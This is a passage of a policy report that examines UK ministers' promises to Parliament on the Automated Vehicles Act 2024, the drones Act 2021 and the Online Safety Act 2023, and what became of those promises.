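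The gain is limited because ministers need only frame the principles "with a view to" achieving the standard, which does not guarantee how the cars will perform. Section 1 also still says "acceptably safe". An MP tried to change that to "high" in the Commons, arguing that if the government thought such words were open to interpretation, the courts would probably have to interpret them (Street Guide), but the wording stayed the same.

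### The advisory council

Liddle mainly asked for a permanent advisory council. He proposed it at committee stage as a probing amendment, arguing that if the government would not put high standards into law, it needed some other way to reassure the public. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, supported him on behalf of disabled people, who are often consulted too late to change anything.

His amendment at report stage would have given the Transport Secretary six months to set up the council. Its members would have represented road users, disabled people, trade unions, the industry, the emergency services and highway authorities, and it would have reported regularly to Parliament. Davies objected that at least 11 groups would need seats, and that Parliament and the independent accident inspectors could do its work. Peers rejected the amendment by 204 votes to 200, according to the House of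 Lords' *Automated Vehicles Bill undergoes further Lords scrutiny* (2024).

Gavin Newlands of the Scottish National Party tried again in the Commons committee and lost by nine votes to five. Anthony Browne, the Commons minister, said the government was already listening in at least six ways and that he feared "death by consultation". He also told opposition MPs, before Labour won the general election that July, that they should win an election if they wanted to give the government instructions (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Public Bill Committees debates in the Commons on 19th Mar*, 2024).

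The new government did not use its majority to revive the council. On 17 June 2026 Simon Lightwood, who had led for Labour on accessibility in that committee and was now a minister, announced the statutory consultation on the draft statement. He planned to seek the views of the three kinds of organisation named in the Act (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

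Davies had promised that this consultation would be open to everyone, including trade unions, and any member of the public could respond until 9 September 2026. But an open invitation does not guarantee that every interested group will respond. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, which ran from June to September 2025. They included 11 from road safety and road user groups, nine from insurers and seven from vehicle or technology companies, but none from a disability group. Disability groups may have spoken to the department by other routes. A seat on a council would not have ensured that anyone attended, but ministers would have had a duty to find somebody to fill it.

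### Accessibility and the passenger permits

The 2024 Act lets companies carry paying passengers under a new kind of permit. Taxi and bus law assumes a driver, so a service with a permit is exempt from that law while it keeps to the permit's terms. But many of the duties that help disabled passengers fall on the driver, and the exemption removes those too.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, led a group of amendments at report stage that would have required accessible vehicles and services. Davies answered that one of them would cover vans and tractors, and that making every self-driving taxi fully wheelchair accessible would go further than the law does for ordinary taxis and would make the British market unviable. Instead of accepting a duty, he said the government would set up an accessibility advisory panel in a "more flexible, non-statutory form" and use lessons from the first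 services to write national accessibility standards for permits. He also promised to consider how permit conditions could follow the spirit of the Equality Act. Holmes called the position "desperately disappointing" and withdrew his amendment.

In the Commons, Lightwood proposed copying a rule that already applies to buses, so that ministers could require services to announce and display stops and diversions. He described a passenger with sight loss whose car is diverted and who must choose whether to carry on or get out elsewhere. The passenger could not choose if the car showed the options only on a map. Browne said permits could already include such conditions and that a fixed rule would not suit every service. He repeated the promise of a panel.

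Davies said that the Law Commissions had recommended both the panel and the focus on learning from early services, and that the government's only choice of its own was to make the panel non-statutory. None of this came from Parliament. The Act requires permit authorities to consider whether a service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, and permit holders must publish reports on what they do for these passengers. So a company can get a permit for a service that some disabled people cannot use, as long as the service helps officials to learn.

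Permit applications opened in 2026, alongside the pilots of vehicles without safety drivers, and the government appears to have set up the panel to advise on them. If so, it kept its promise of a panel, which was easy to do because nobody had specified what the panel must achieve or whether ministers must publish its advice. The national standards are not yet due because the government said it would base them on the experience of services that are only now starting.

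### The Scottish dispute

Clause 50 lets the Transport Secretary change how existing traffic law applies to the user-in-charge. Ministers wanted to adjust the thousands of traffic offences, all written for human drivers, without a new Act each time. The power extends to Acts of the Scottish Parliament and the Welsh Senedd.

On 19 March Newlands read the committee two government documents. The policy notes published with the bill said ministers would lay any proposed amendments affecting Scottish or Welsh Acts before the Scottish Parliament or the Senedd. The government's memorandum on delegated powers said those parliaments would be able to "closely scrutinise" such regulations. But the bill gave them no such role. Regulations made by the Transport Secretary need approval only from the two Houses at Westminster.

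Browne argued that immunity for the user-in-charge was reserved to Westminster and affected Scottish law only incidentally. He said drivers should not break the law by accident when they crossed the border. Newlands replied that they already could, because Scotland has a lower drink-drive limit. Newlands's amendment to exclude Scottish and Welsh legislation lost by ten votes to five.

The minister had offered to meet the Scottish transport secretary, and Grahame Morris, a Labour MP, asked whether that was an assurance or an undertaking. "It is definitely an undertaking", Browne said. But the committee approved clause 50 that afternoon, before any meeting took place. The promise appeared only in published documents, so it was not strictly a ministerial commitment, but if it is judged as one, it was not kept. The Welsh government had more success on a smaller point, when it asked for the power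 to make highway authorities publish traffic restrictions digitally and the same committee agreed government amendments to provide it.

### The promised principle on equality and fairness

Self-driving cars could make roads safer on average while making them more dangerous for some people. The Law Commissions had reported that cyclists, motorcyclists, horse riders and others were worried about this, and expected the safety standard to deal with it. The government wrote in its policy notes that the statement was "likely to include" a principle on equality and fairness. In committee on 10 January, Davies said only that ministers would "of course" consider the matter explicitly. On 6 February he confirmed that the statement "will include an explicit principle on equality and fairness". Tunnicliffe noticed the change of verb and welcomed it.

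Davies was less definite about the rest of the promise. He said the principle "could" declare that overall benefits should not come at the expense of any group, that further detail "could" require representative training data, and that consultation would shape the exact framing. Later in the same debate he said more firmly that the statement would deal with areas where safety and accessibility overlap, "for example in the training of human detection systems".

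The draft of June 2026 has ten principles, and three of them bear on the promise.

| What Davies told the Lords, February 2024 | Draft statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| An explicit principle on equality and fairness | No principle has that name. Under principle 6 vehicles should improve road safety "for all" |
| Benefits should not come at the expense of any group (an example) | Principle 6: avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" |
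| Training data must represent different sectors of society (an example) | Principle 10: data used for comparison with human drivers should represent similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding |
| The statement will address the training of systems that detect people | Principle 7: interact safely with all road users, and be considerate around children, older adults, disabled people and others at risk |

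The word "disproportionate" weakens the second of these. If self-driving cars cut road deaths by 30 per cent overall but raised deaths among cyclists by 3 per cent, they would fail under Davies's example wording, but under principle 6 the company could argue that the 3 per cent rise is not disproportionate to the lives saved. Elsewhere in the same paper, the Department for Transport writes that better road safety "should not come at the expense to safety of any groups". That is close to what Davies said, but it appears in the department's explanation and not in the draft statement, and only the statement will guide the Transport Secretary.

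Davies's point about data concerned the people a car must recognise, whereas Principle 10 is about the drivers it is compared with. A company could meet the principle with excellent data on careful British motorists and very few images of wheelchair users. Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence had raised this problem. They pointed to facial recognition systems that fail on faces that are not white, and asked whether a car would recognise a mobility aid, a guide dog or a child too short for its sensors to pick out. Of the 59 who answered the question, 85 per cent wanted a principle on equality and fairness.

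The department could reply that results matter more than training data, since a car that does not detect wheelchair users fails principle 7 however its makers trained it. That is a reasonable way to write a standard if officials include enough wheelchair users when they test the car, but the draft does not require them to.

The promise is not yet due because Parliament has not yet approved a statement. If the draft becomes final unchanged, the promise will have been kept in altered form. Principle 6 would still improve on the 2018 Act. In 2017 Oliver Letwin worried that ministers could consider only whether a car was safe, not whom it endangered. Principle 6 would let them refuse a car that shifted too much of the risk on to one group.

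### Equivalent, not higher

Amendment 3 let ministers set a standard either "equivalent to" or "higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The department chose "equivalent to". Some respondents in 2025 had called this unambitious for machines that do not get tired or distracted. Others, mostly from industry, said that nobody could define or measure a higher standard, and that it would delay the introduction of cars that might save lives.

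The department agreed with the second group. It noted that many of the behaviours people listed for a "higher" standard were consistent with those they suggested for a careful and competent driver. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation, which would require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" and could come into force in early 2027.

The department supported the choice with figures from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. These figures compare the cars mainly with ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted drivers, so they do not show that the cars beat careful drivers by the same margin.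 The department also warned that the figures come from one company and that none of the miles were driven in Britain. They still make it harder to argue that a higher standard could not be met.

By the government's own reasoning, though, the public's attitude to risk mattered more than industry's difficulties. Davies had told peers that this attitude was "the only objective answer" to how safe is safe enough. The evidence on it was mixed. In six workshops run for the department, people gave the careful and competent standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it was higher than average, but they found the phrase ambiguous. A report by the consultancy DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

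The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because the first fleets will be too small to produce statistically reliable results and collision figures are available only after a car is on the road. Davies had resisted Lord Berkeley's statistical definition of safety in February 2024 for a different reason, arguing that safety depends on public confidence.

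### What the draft leaves out

The department left cyber resilience and explainability out of the principles. Explainability means that people can find out why a car did what it did. Of the 61 people and organisations who answered a question about these omissions, 61 per cent agreed with them and 26 per cent disagreed. Most of those who disagreed wanted one or both of the two added. On cyber security, they argued that the approval of a new model is a single check, while attackers keep finding new methods. On explainability, they argued that the public will not trust a car whose decisions nobody can explain, and that it is harder to show that a car treats people fairly without explanations.

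Leaving out cyber security did not break a promise. Davies had told peers that officials would test it when approving a model and when judging whether a company was fit to be authorised. He had also said that the approval tests would check that vehicles stay secure throughout their lives. The critics doubt this last assurance.

The draft also does not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person. Randerson asked about this on 10 January 2024 because she had read that drivers would get ten seconds, which seemed short for someone who had been relaxing. Davies could not say where the figure came from but promised to reply, and by 15 January he had written to peers. Liddle took the letter to mean that the department had not yet decided and that the time might vary with the circumstances (Parallel Parliament, *All 7 Lord Liddle contributions to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).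 The question is still open, though the department says other parts of the rules will deal with it.

### A later start

When the Act passed, ministers expected the whole system to be working in 2026. Browne had told MPs in March 2024 that consultations on the regulations would take about two years. The department began its call for evidence on the principles in June 2025, more than a year after the Act passed, and published the draft a year later. It now expects the full system to be working in the second half of 2027.

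The pilots went ahead without authorisation under the 2024 Act, using vehicles that qualify through the 2018 list. The government's motoring agencies assess these vehicles with a framework adapted from the one for driving examiners, and it tests much the same behaviours as the draft principles. But the standard that peers put into section 2 covers only vehicles authorised under the 2024 Act, so it does not apply to the first cars to carry passengers in Britain with nobody at the wheel.

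Lightwood plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, and Amendment 7 requires both Houses to approve it. They can approve or reject the statement but cannot amend it, so a member who objects to the word "disproportionate" will have to decide whether to vote against the statement and risk delaying the whole system.

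## The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021

The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 contains almost no rules on how to fly a drone, whereas the Automated Vehicles Act sets a general safety standard and leaves the detail to ministers. The 2021 Act gives the police powers to enforce rules that ministers make elsewhere, mainly in the Air Navigation Order 2016, which is delegated legislation. Members who wanted safer drones therefore spent much of their time discussing rules that were not in the bill, and the minister could reply that those rules already existed or would follow.

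Aircraft encounters with drones rose from six in 2014 to 126 in 2018, according to Parallel Parliament's *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Bill [HL]*. In December 2018 drone sightings at Gatwick Airport disrupted more than 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The government introduced a bill in October 2019, but it fell with that December's election, and ministers reintroduced it in January 2020. The Lords committee sat in February 2020, and report stage came eleven months later, after the pandemic had grounded most airlines. Parliament passed the bill in April 2021. Parts 1 and 2 concern airspace and air traffic control, and only Part 3 concerns drones.

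### The police powers

Baroness Vere of Norbiton, the Conservative transport minister in the Lords, illustrated the problem with the example of someone who flies a drone illegally over a crowded area and has put it in the car by the time an officer arrives. The officer had no power to search the car.

Under Part 3, a police officer can order a person to land a drone if the officer has reasonable grounds to believe that the person controls it and to suspect an offence. The officer can stop and search people and vehicles for the more serious offences. For lesser ones, such as flying too close to people, the officer must also suspect a purpose such as endangering an aircraft or harassing someone. Pilots must show proof of competence and any permission they need, on the spot or at a police station within seven days. For minor offences that caused no harm, the police can give an adult a fixed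 penalty, payable within 21 days. Regulations set the amount of the penalty and which offences qualify.

Lord Craig of Radley, a crossbencher and former head of the Royal Air Force, asked whether a person "controls" a drone that is following a pre-programmed route, and tabled amendments to make explicit that they do. He withdrew the amendments after Vere answered that the existing words covered both manual and pre-programmed flight. Her reply is a rare example of a ministerial statement that might help a court under Pepper v Hart, because she clearly explained the meaning of a doubtful word.

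Craig and Lord Campbell-Savours also wanted the police to be able to confiscate drones as a deterrent. Vere thought this disproportionate for minor offences. She said the police could already seize a drone as evidence, and that a fine of up to £2,500 would hurt more than losing a £500 drone. Viscount Goschen pointed out that the authorities seize and destroy untaxed cars. Vere said she was "not against this" and would ask officials to look for more examples, but the government's amendments at report stage did not add the power.

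### Remote identification within three years

When the committee sat, owners already had to register drones of 250 grams or more, and pilots had to pass an online test. Pilots also had to keep drones below 400 feet and within sight, unless the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the regulator, gave permission. Two EU regulations, which Britain kept after Brexit, added standards for the drones themselves and further rules for flying them.

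Baroness Randerson, a Liberal Democrat who had pressed for drone laws for years, wanted stricter rules in the Act. Her Amendment 32, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Bill [HL] Debate* (2020), would have banned flying a drone unless it was broadcasting an identifier linked to the register and had working geo-fencing, which is software that keeps drones out of restricted areas. Randerson compared the identifier to a car's number plate. The authorities could use it to find the owner of a drone that strayed too near an airport, and if someone had switched it off, they would know at once that the flight was probably not just careless.

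No committee questioned witnesses on the bill because it had started in the Lords, but Randerson drew on briefings from the drone maker DJI and the pilots' union BALPA. A Commons select committee had also heard evidence on drones and recommended that all manufacturers fit such features, according to SCL's *Lords Science and Technology Committee*, whose headline wrongly names the Lords.

Vere doubted that identifiers would have helped at Gatwick, where people could see the drones above the runway and still could not stop them. But she mainly argued that EU rules already required what Randerson wanted, after a transition period. She told peers on 12 February 2020 that within three years "electronic conspicuity and remote ID will be a requirement for all ...", and that the same period applied to geo-fencing. Randerson withdrew the amendment.

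The requirement was still not in place when the three years ended. In 2023 the Department for Transport paid for the CAA to review the rules, and the CAA opened a consultation that November. *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) set out the CAA's recommendations, and ministers put them into regulations in October 2025.

| What Vere said | When it was due | What happened | Outcome |
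|---|---|---|---|
| Remote identification for all drones | By February 2023 at the latest | Required from January 2026 for most new classes of drone, and from January 2028 for many others | Kept late for the first group, not kept for the rest |
| Product standards and class markings on new drones | January 2023 | UK standards and class markings from January 2026 | Kept late |
| Geo-fencing | By February 2023 at the latest | Geo-awareness from January 2026 for some classes, with geo-fencing postponed | Kept in altered form, and late |

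A class marking shows which safety standards a drone meets and so where people may fly it. Geo-awareness is weaker than geo-fencing because it warns the pilot that the drone is near or inside a restricted area but lets the pilot keep flying. Vere had spoken as if EU law required both.

She had also treated remote identification and electronic conspicuity as the same thing, but the CAA says they are separate systems. Remote identification broadcasts a drone's identity and position by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a nearby officer can receive them on a phone and trace the registered operator. Electronic conspicuity makes a drone known to other aircraft and air traffic control, usually through a transponder. The 2026 rule helps the police find a careless pilot, but it does not by itself warn an airliner of a drone ahead.

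The CAA blamed part of the delay on new evidence and on the change of government in 2024. These reasons do not explain why the consultation opened only after the date Vere had given. Model aircraft flyers may have influenced the timetable. In 2020 Vere joked that they would write to every peer to defend the three-year transition. They sent 2,681 of the 3,477 online responses to the consultation. The CAA gave model aircraft until 2028, with an exemption for members of authorised clubs flying at their club's site.

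The law now requires something close to what Randerson proposed in 2020, including the link to the register and the exemptions, but there is little sign that her amendment caused it. The idea was already in EU law when she tabled it, and the CAA traces the present rule to the 2023 consultation. Ministers signed the regulations on 20 October 2025 and laid them before Parliament the next day, under a procedure that lets them stand without a vote unless either House objects (UK Parliament's *Unmanned Aircraft (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Work package* (2025)).

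### The review that peers voted down

Randerson's other amendment in committee, a probing one, proposed a review of drone law within six months, covering privacy, remote identification, geo-fencing, weaponised drones and a minimum age. She said she wanted "to encourage the Minister to go back to her department" and return with firmer measures. Vere promised only that the government would keep the legislation under review.

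At report stage, on 21 January 2021, Randerson brought back a longer version, which required a review every year, and put it to a vote. Lord Rosser supported her for Labour. He said ministers told Parliament that they kept many kinds of laws under continuous review, and that a field changing this fast needed a review duty in the Act. Lord Balfe, the president of BALPA, also wanted regular reviews but thought this was the wrong bill for them.

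Vere agreed with Balfe about the bill, since it only attached police powers to offences created elsewhere. She added that a statutory review of the Air Navigation Order was due by August 2021. Randerson had considered the plans for the review too narrow. She lost the vote by 274 to 255.

The CAA's later review covered some of her subjects, including remote identification, geo-fencing and what young pilots need to know. Its proposals did not include privacy, weaponised drones or a minimum age, and it dealt with how people fly, not how the police use their powers. Vere's promise of continuous review did cover the police powers, but she gave no date and did not say the government would publish anything. People outside government therefore cannot easily tell whether it kept the promise.

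### What "the same objective" referred to

Earlier that afternoon Vere had made much more specific promises, none of them about drones. Lord Tunnicliffe, who led for Labour, had tabled amendments on Part 1, which lets the Transport Secretary order an airport to redesign its flight paths. Amendment 13 would have required a report within 12 months on how Parts 1 and 2 affected general aviation, meaning light aircraft, gliders and other flying outside the airlines and the military. Tunnicliffe had raised this in committee, where Vere offered further discussions. At report stage she thanked him for the talks that followed and, having consulted the Transport Secretary, committed the government to four things:

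- The body that draws up the master plan for airspace will include a general assessment of the impact on general aviation in every future version, and the CAA will write this requirement into its guidance.
- The government will place each version in the libraries of both Houses.
- The CAA will include a chapter on general aviation in its annual progress report, which will also go to the libraries, with a written ministerial statement.
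- The CAA will report on how Part 1 affects general aviation.

Vere said these actions "achieve the same objective" as Amendment 13 (Parallel Parliament). Tunnicliffe withdrew Amendment 1 and did not move the others.

The promises go further than the amendment because they have no end date. The amendment asked for a single report at a time when, as Vere pointed out, ministers would probably not yet have used the powers. But the promises are not legally binding, so a later minister could drop all four. In committee, Tunnicliffe had welcomed the government's interest in general aviation but worried that it depended on who was Transport Secretary. He wanted a duty to report because it "concentrates the mind" of officials. A full assessment of the promises would need the CAA's guidance and every annual report since 2021.

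Vere made no comparable promise about money. Airports had asked the government to pay for the first stage of airspace redesign because the pandemic had left them short of cash. She replied that the users who benefit should pay. A small airport in difficulty might get help from another airport, from a CAA support fund or, as a last resort, from a government grant. She left the size of the fund to future spending plans. In the Commons, Mike Kane of Labour complained that the body drawing up the master plan was still waiting for money that the Chancellor had promised the year before. The minister, Robert Courts, pointed to existing support such as business rates relief and said passengers should pay. Like Vere, he said a small airport might get help elsewhere, from another sponsor, other funding support or, case by case, a government grant. He added that the government would consider whether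 an airport could pay before ordering it to act.

### One morning in the Commons

On 3 February 2021 Parliament invited written evidence on the bill and said the committee was due to report by 23 February (UK Parliament's *Have your say on the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft* (2021)). The committee met on 9 February and finished the bill by 11:03 that morning, with five further sittings unused, so anyone who had planned around the later date was too late. Only seven of its 17 members attended. Parallel Parliament's *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Bill [Lords] (First sitting)* (2021) lists one piece of written evidence, from BALPA.

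After a short debate, the committee passed clause 16 and Schedule 11, probably the most important provisions for the future. If ministers later make it an offence to fly a swarm of drones over a prison, for example, Schedule 11 lets them add it by regulations to the offences for which the police can stop and search, without a new Act. Ministers can also make regulations creating criminal offences to enforce the rules that came from the EU, though both Houses must approve them. Robert Courts said the aim was to "future-proof" the law as far as possible. According to Vere, the Delegated Powers Committee had raised no concerns about the bill's powers.

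In November 2025, ministers brought forward regulations to revoke and replace existing drone offences (Parallel Parliament's *Draft Unmanned Aircraft (Offences and Consequential Amendments) Regulations 2025 Debate* (2025)). Without this flexibility, the police powers would refer to offences that no longer existed.

This flexibility also made it easy for Courts to answer MPs. BALPA wanted a separate offence of disabling a drone's safety features, such as its lights or height limit. Balfe had raised this in the Lords, and Vere had agreed to take it to her department. When Sam Tarry of Labour raised it again in committee, along with swarms and the turbulence that aircraft leave behind them, Courts said that many of these points were already covered and that the bill could adapt. Neither minister added the offence. Since January 2026, however, the rules have banned flying one of the newer classes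 of drone with its remote identification switched off, which meets part of BALPA's request.

The committee did correct one serious mistake. At report stage the Lords had accepted a long set of government amendments to match recent changes to the Air Navigation Order. Tunnicliffe said his party lacked the resources to work through them all, and his adviser had found nothing of substance. Vere assured him she had found nothing she "could not describe as minor or technical". But the amendments had accidentally removed the more serious Scottish offences from the list of offences for which police could get a search warrant. In committee, Courts restored them, and Vere apologised to the Lords in April.

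### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

By the final Lords debate, on 20 April 2021, the CAA had approved trials in which drones flew beyond the pilot's sight. Craig said the instructions for policing drones would have to reflect this (Parallel Parliament's *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Bill [HL]*). Vere thanked peers but made no commitment.

His point weakened an answer Vere had given in committee. Lord Berkeley had asked how an officer would know who was flying a drone when the pilot might be sitting in a car. Vere said that a drone had to stay within its pilot's sight, so the officer would probably be able to see the pilot too. That does not hold for a drone inspecting a pipeline while its pilot sits in a control room many miles away. Remote identification now lets an officer trace the registered operator of such a drone, but the officer still has to find the person controlling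 it before ordering them to land it.

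## The Online Safety Act 2023

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes companies responsible for reducing the harm people suffer on their websites and apps. It took more than four years to go from a White Paper (a document that sets out plans for a law) to the statute book, and it is the only one of the six Acts that a parliamentary committee examined in draft. Ministers gave way on many points while the bill was in Parliament, including which companies should have the heaviest duties, but the rules they later made on that point were much as they had first intended.

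### Duties and categories

Jeremy Wright was the Secretary of State whose department produced the White Paper in April 2019. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence given to peers on 3 November 2026, records his account of the choice between writing a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms and imposing a general duty of care. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a trustee of the foundation Carnegie UK, persuaded him that a list would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished. Under a duty of care, each company has to work out how its own service could harm people and then reduce the risk.

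The duties apply to search engines and to user-to-user services, where people see what other users post, such as social networks and model railway forums. All these services must act against illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from material such as pornography and the promotion of self-harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice describing measures that would satisfy these duties. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global revenue and can take steps to block a service.

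Ofcom also sorts some services into categories with extra duties. Carnegie UK's *The Online Safety Bill* describes three: Category 1 for user-to-user services of significant size and functionality, Category 2A for large search engines, and Category 2B for other user-to-user services above a size threshold. Category 1 services have the most duties. They must enforce their own terms of service, let adults verify their identity and control what they see, protect journalism, and keep fraudulent advertisements off the site. Ministers set the thresholds in delegated legislation after Ofcom advises them.

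### What the joint committee changed

The government published a draft bill in May 2021, and a joint committee of MPs and peers, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, examined it. Collins told MPs that in 11 sitting weeks the committee questioned 50 witnesses, received more than 200 written submissions and held four round tables (House of Commons, *Draft Online Safety Bill Report*, 2022). The committee agreed its report unanimously.

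In March 2022 the UK government said it had strengthened the bill by "incorporating 66 of the Joint Committee's recommendations" (*Government response to the Joint Committee report*, 2022). That count is the government's own, and the government did not always change the bill when it agreed with the committee. For example, the committee wanted the bill to open with a list of safety objectives. The government agreed with every objective but left the list out, saying the bill already met them.

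The committee did change the bill on fraudulent advertising. The draft exempted paid-for advertisements, so the Act would have covered a fake investment scheme posted by a user but not one that a fraudster paid the site to show. Collins said this would encourage sites to promote scams. Margaret Hodge, a Labour MP, added that platforms profited twice, because the financial regulator was also paying them to rank legitimate websites above the scams. The committee recommended deleting the exemption, which would have put advertisements under the same duties as other content. Ministers instead wrote a separate duty that covers only fraud and applies only to Category 1 services and large search engines. They dropped the exemption for ordinary posts that somebody pays to promote, and left other harmful advertising to a separate review.

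Two Commons select committees and the financial regulator had also pressed for this, and the Prime Minister had told MPs in July 2021 that tackling online fraud was a key objective of the bill. Ministers therefore already had the aim, and the committee and its witnesses showed them that their draft could not achieve it.

The second change concerned pornography, which the draft bill covered on social media but not on dedicated sites that publish their own material. The government accepted the committee's point and added a duty on every service that publishes pornography to keep children out. Ministers tightened this duty during the Lords stages by requiring "highly effective" age checks.

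These two changes affected companies at very different times. The pornography duty applies to sites of any size, so Ofcom could act as soon as it was in force. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) dates from January 2025. On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information, and reported that the site had since introduced the checks. The advertising duty depends on the categories, so Ofcom first had to decide which services belonged in them, and it published its decisions in July 2026. According to the timetable that Ofcom (2023) issued in October 2023 and last updated in July 2026, it will settle by mid-2027 how companies must carry out the duty. That would be more than five years after ministers announced it.

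### What the government refused

The committee wanted the codes of practice to be binding, so that Ofcom could set minimum standards. The government replied that there was no obvious precedent for this, and that a company should be free to use another method if it protected users equally well. But it strengthened the requirement for companies to document and justify any alternative.

By November 2026 several of the people behind the Act thought Ofcom was doing too little with its codes. Woods told the Communications and Digital Committee that the codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. She had assumed that Ofcom would go further without explicit instructions. Collins complained that Ofcom does not think companies have to look for illegal content before anyone reports it, although he believes the Act requires this. These witnesses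 helped to create the law, and Wright admitted to "a sense of parental responsibility" for it, so they have some reason to blame the regulator before the Act's design. Binding codes would not have solved their problem, because Ofcom would still have decided what to put in them.

The government's other major refusal concerned how services were categorised. The committee recommended sorting them by risk, reach, user base, safety record and business model, using risk profiles that Ofcom had to draw up anyway. This would give small but dangerous services suitable duties and spare harmless services unnecessary ones, however large they were. The government answered that its categories already took account of risk, since abuse can do more harm when it reaches a larger audience. It also did not want to burden small companies.

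### One word in Schedule 11

Members returned to the categories at every stage. In May 2022 a minister rejected a cross-party amendment in the Commons committee. Alex Davies-Jones of Labour said the amendment could have solved the problem. She was worried about sites such as 4chan and BitChute, which she said regularly hosted far-right and antisemitic content.

Schedule 11 of the bill required the Secretary of State to set the Category 1 threshold by number of users and by functionalities, such as sharing posts or sending messages. In the Lords committee in 2023, Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a Conservative former cabinet minister, moved Amendment 192 to add "significant risk of harm". Parallel Parliament's *All 13 Baroness Morgan of Cotes contributions to the Online Safety Act* records the debate. Lord Parkinson, the minister, replied that the riskiest material was illegal content and content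 harmful to children, which the bill dealt with on services of every size, and that adults could choose for themselves what legal content to see. He offered further talks, and Morgan withdrew the amendment. She warned that a future government would come under pressure to act against a small platform full of deeply harmful material and would want the power to do so.

The talks did not settle the matter, and Morgan returned at report stage with a simpler change, Amendment 245, which replaced "and" with "or" in Schedule 11. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) repeated the case for it in *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill* on 18 July, the day before the vote. Peers passed it by 196 votes to 183, according to the House of Lords' *Online Safety Bill* (2023). Only three Conservatives, including Morgan, voted for it, but 26 crossbenchers did, twice the winning margin.

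A hypothetical forum with 40,000 British users that exists to celebrate racist attacks shows the difference. Under "and", a threshold had to include a number of users, and any number aimed at the largest platforms would have excluded the forum. Under "or", a minister could base a threshold on functions alone, for example by covering every service where people can post anonymously and share others' posts. That threshold would put the forum in Category 1 with Facebook.

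However, the change to "or" only let ministers choose between size and functions, whereas Morgan's first amendment had referred to risk. A model railway forum may also have exactly the same functions as the racist one, so a threshold wide enough to catch the racist forum would probably catch both.

The other weakness was the test ministers must apply when they set the threshold. In March 2022 the government said this test was how user numbers and functions affect the risk of harm to adults. Ministers later removed the bill's duties on legal content harmful to adults. According to Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026), ministers now have to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads. A forum with few readers will score low on that test even if its content is vile.

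The Commons accepted the amendment on 12 September 2023. Paul Scully, the minister, thanked Morgan and Wright for their campaign on "small but risky platforms". In the House of Commons' *Online Safety Bill* (2023), he said the Secretary of State would "now have the discretion to decide" whether to rely on user numbers, functions or both. He added that "only the most high risk user-to-user services" were still expected to be in Category 1.

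Scully also amended the clause on Ofcom's list of "emerging" services, which are those close to the Category 1 threshold. The clause was drafted on the assumption that every threshold would include a number of users. He explained that a service could now plausibly qualify for Category 1 under a threshold that did not include one.

### Thresholds by size

Ofcom sent ministers its research and advice in February 2024. The government made the regulations in 2025, and every threshold in them includes a minimum number of users. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, published on 10 July 2026, sets out the thresholds and lists the services that meet them.

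| Category | Monthly UK users | Other conditions | Services on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | Uses a content recommender system, which selects posts to show each user | 11 in all under either Category 1 threshold, including YouTube, TikTok, X, Quora and Roblox |
| 1 (alternative) | More than 7 million | Uses a recommender system and lets users forward or share posts | Counted above |
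| 2A | More than 7 million | A search engine that does more than search selected sites on one subject | 4, including Google Search, Bing and the search feature of ChatGPT, though not the whole chatbot |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Lets users send direct messages | 24, including Discord, Pornhub, Mumsnet, Strava and Uber Eats |

Neither 4chan nor BitChute is on the register. Ofcom explains that it cannot add a service with too few users, whatever the risk.

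Peers protested about the regulations in 2025. They had defeated an earlier government to let ministers regulate small, high-risk sites, but the regulations covered none. The government defended its decision by saying that Ofcom's evidence supported thresholds based on size. That is a fair defence under the Act, which is concerned with how widely content spreads, because large services spread it most widely. But the evidence gives little indication of which services do the most harm to their users, which was Morgan's concern. Ministers were also responsible for deciding the thresholds, on which Ofcom only advised.

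The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, objected to the regulations for the opposite reason. It feared that they would put a large encyclopedia in Category 1, and asked the High Court to review regulation 3, which sets the Category 1 thresholds. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* calls this the first High Court case under the Act. The claimants argued that Category 1 status would significantly damage Wikipedia, according to Mondaq's *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's challenge to Online Safety Act thresholds*. The court dismissed the claim in August 2025 but left open the possibility of later challenges.

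The case delayed the register by about a year, since lawyers had expected it in summer 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. Ofcom changed its plans in light of the judgment. When the register came out, Wikipedia was only on the emerging list, which imposes no extra duties. A service needs three-quarters of the users in a Category 1 threshold to join that list, which means 25.5 million or 5.25 million users.

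The joint committee had proposed sorting services by risk to avoid both complaints.

### A power left unused

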